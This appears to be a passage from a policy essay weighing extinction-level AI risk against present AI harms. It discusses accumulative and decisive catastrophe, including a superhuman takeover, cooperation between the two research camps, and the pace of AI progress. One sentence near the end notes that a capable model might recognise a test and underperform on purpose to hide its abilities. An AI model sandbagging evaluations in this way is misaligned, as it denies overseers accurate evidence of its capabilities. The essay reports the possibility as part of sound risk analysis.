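People who prioritise preventing catastrophe usually argue that extinction would destroy a vast future, so even a tiny reduction in its probability has enormous expected value. But the size of that future depends on later risks. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of catastrophe in every century, which is Ord's estimate for the present one, it could expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that only to six. Reducing extinction risk now has enormous expected value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there.

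A 1% chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the case for prioritising that risk doesn't depend on counting future generations. Whether it should outweigh present harms depends mostly on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

The best argument for putting documented harm first is that it is more tractable, because the victims are identifiable and researchers can measure whether a remedy worked. But governments that act only on documented harm will act too late whenever the damage is sudden or permanent. Even slow damage can go undocumented for decades, as the harm from lead did. Critics of extinction talk can fairly ask for evidence that a safety project works, but it is unreasonable for them to insist on waiting until the catastrophe happens.

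### Present harms as causes of later catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms because they think present harms make catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe several routes to catastrophe that require no AI more advanced than today's. False claims spread through systems that promote whatever holds people's attention, and a misinformed public responds badly to a pandemic or climate change. Rivalry between countries over AI raises the risk of nuclear war and encourages developers to skip safety work. Surveillance could help a repressive government last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

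Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superhuman system, from an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms interact and weaken institutions until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and each problem makes the others harder to fix.

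These routes are plausible, but neither paper estimates how much risk they carry. Almost anything that weakens a society, including poor schools, could count as a contributor, so the size of the contribution matters. In the earlier example, the near harm cost 100 units and the catastrophe 3,000. If the near harm also raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its expected cost would rise to 103, and the near share would barely move from 25%. If it raised the chance by five percentage points, its expected cost would be 250 and the near share 45%.

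The argument also changes which present harms take priority. Disinformation and surveillance would matter more, while a wrongful arrest might count for little because it hardly affects the survival of civilisation. Those who work on behalf of people who are wrongfully arrested have good reason to object.

### Agreeing on policy but not on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two camps cooperate on particular policies without resolving their dispute. They borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", which suits cases where people urgently need to act but can't settle a disagreement soon. For example, countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from. In a related argument, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) call for separating the assessment of each AI risk from the politics of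 risk, and warn that the quarrel could leave both kinds of risk uncontrolled.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with three historical cases. They think nanotechnology researchers lost a chance to influence policy because of the public quarrel between Drexler and Smalley, whereas biologists at Asilomar and scientists who opposed missile defences gained influence by working together. Three selected cases are weak evidence. American funding for research on nanotechnology's risks grew despite the quarrel, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Asilomar does support the idea of a narrow agreement, since its participants produced usable rules partly by leaving out the most divisive subjects.

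Such agreements only postpone some of the conflict. If a law covers both biased software and runaway systems but funds only 50 inspectors, somebody still has to decide what they inspect. Joint policies can also leave out valuable work that only one camp wants, such as project B. Joint policies are a good place to start, but each camp still needs some money of its own.

### Feedback and speed

AI differs from the earlier technologies most obviously in how fast it is advancing. Biologists took almost four years to loosen the first gene-splicing rules, and governments took 13 to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty. At the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold in four years. The trend may well slow before then, but a regulator who takes four years to revise a rule should expect it to be badly out of date.

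AI may also speed up its own development, which refrigerants and leaded petrol could not do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If so, forecasts based on the older trend will again underestimate the pace of progress.

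Feedback on AI risks is better in some ways than it was for the atomic bomb and worse in others. More than a billion people use AI, which exposes many faults quickly, and researchers can run the same test on each new model. This gives people preparing for later systems some of the practice that AI Impacts found in most of its historical cases. But a capable model, unlike a CFC, might recognise a test and hide what it can do, so METR checked whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose.

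The companies also own much of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but governments and outside funders can't check how strong the evidence for the doubling is, even though that evidence bears directly on how soon they need to act.
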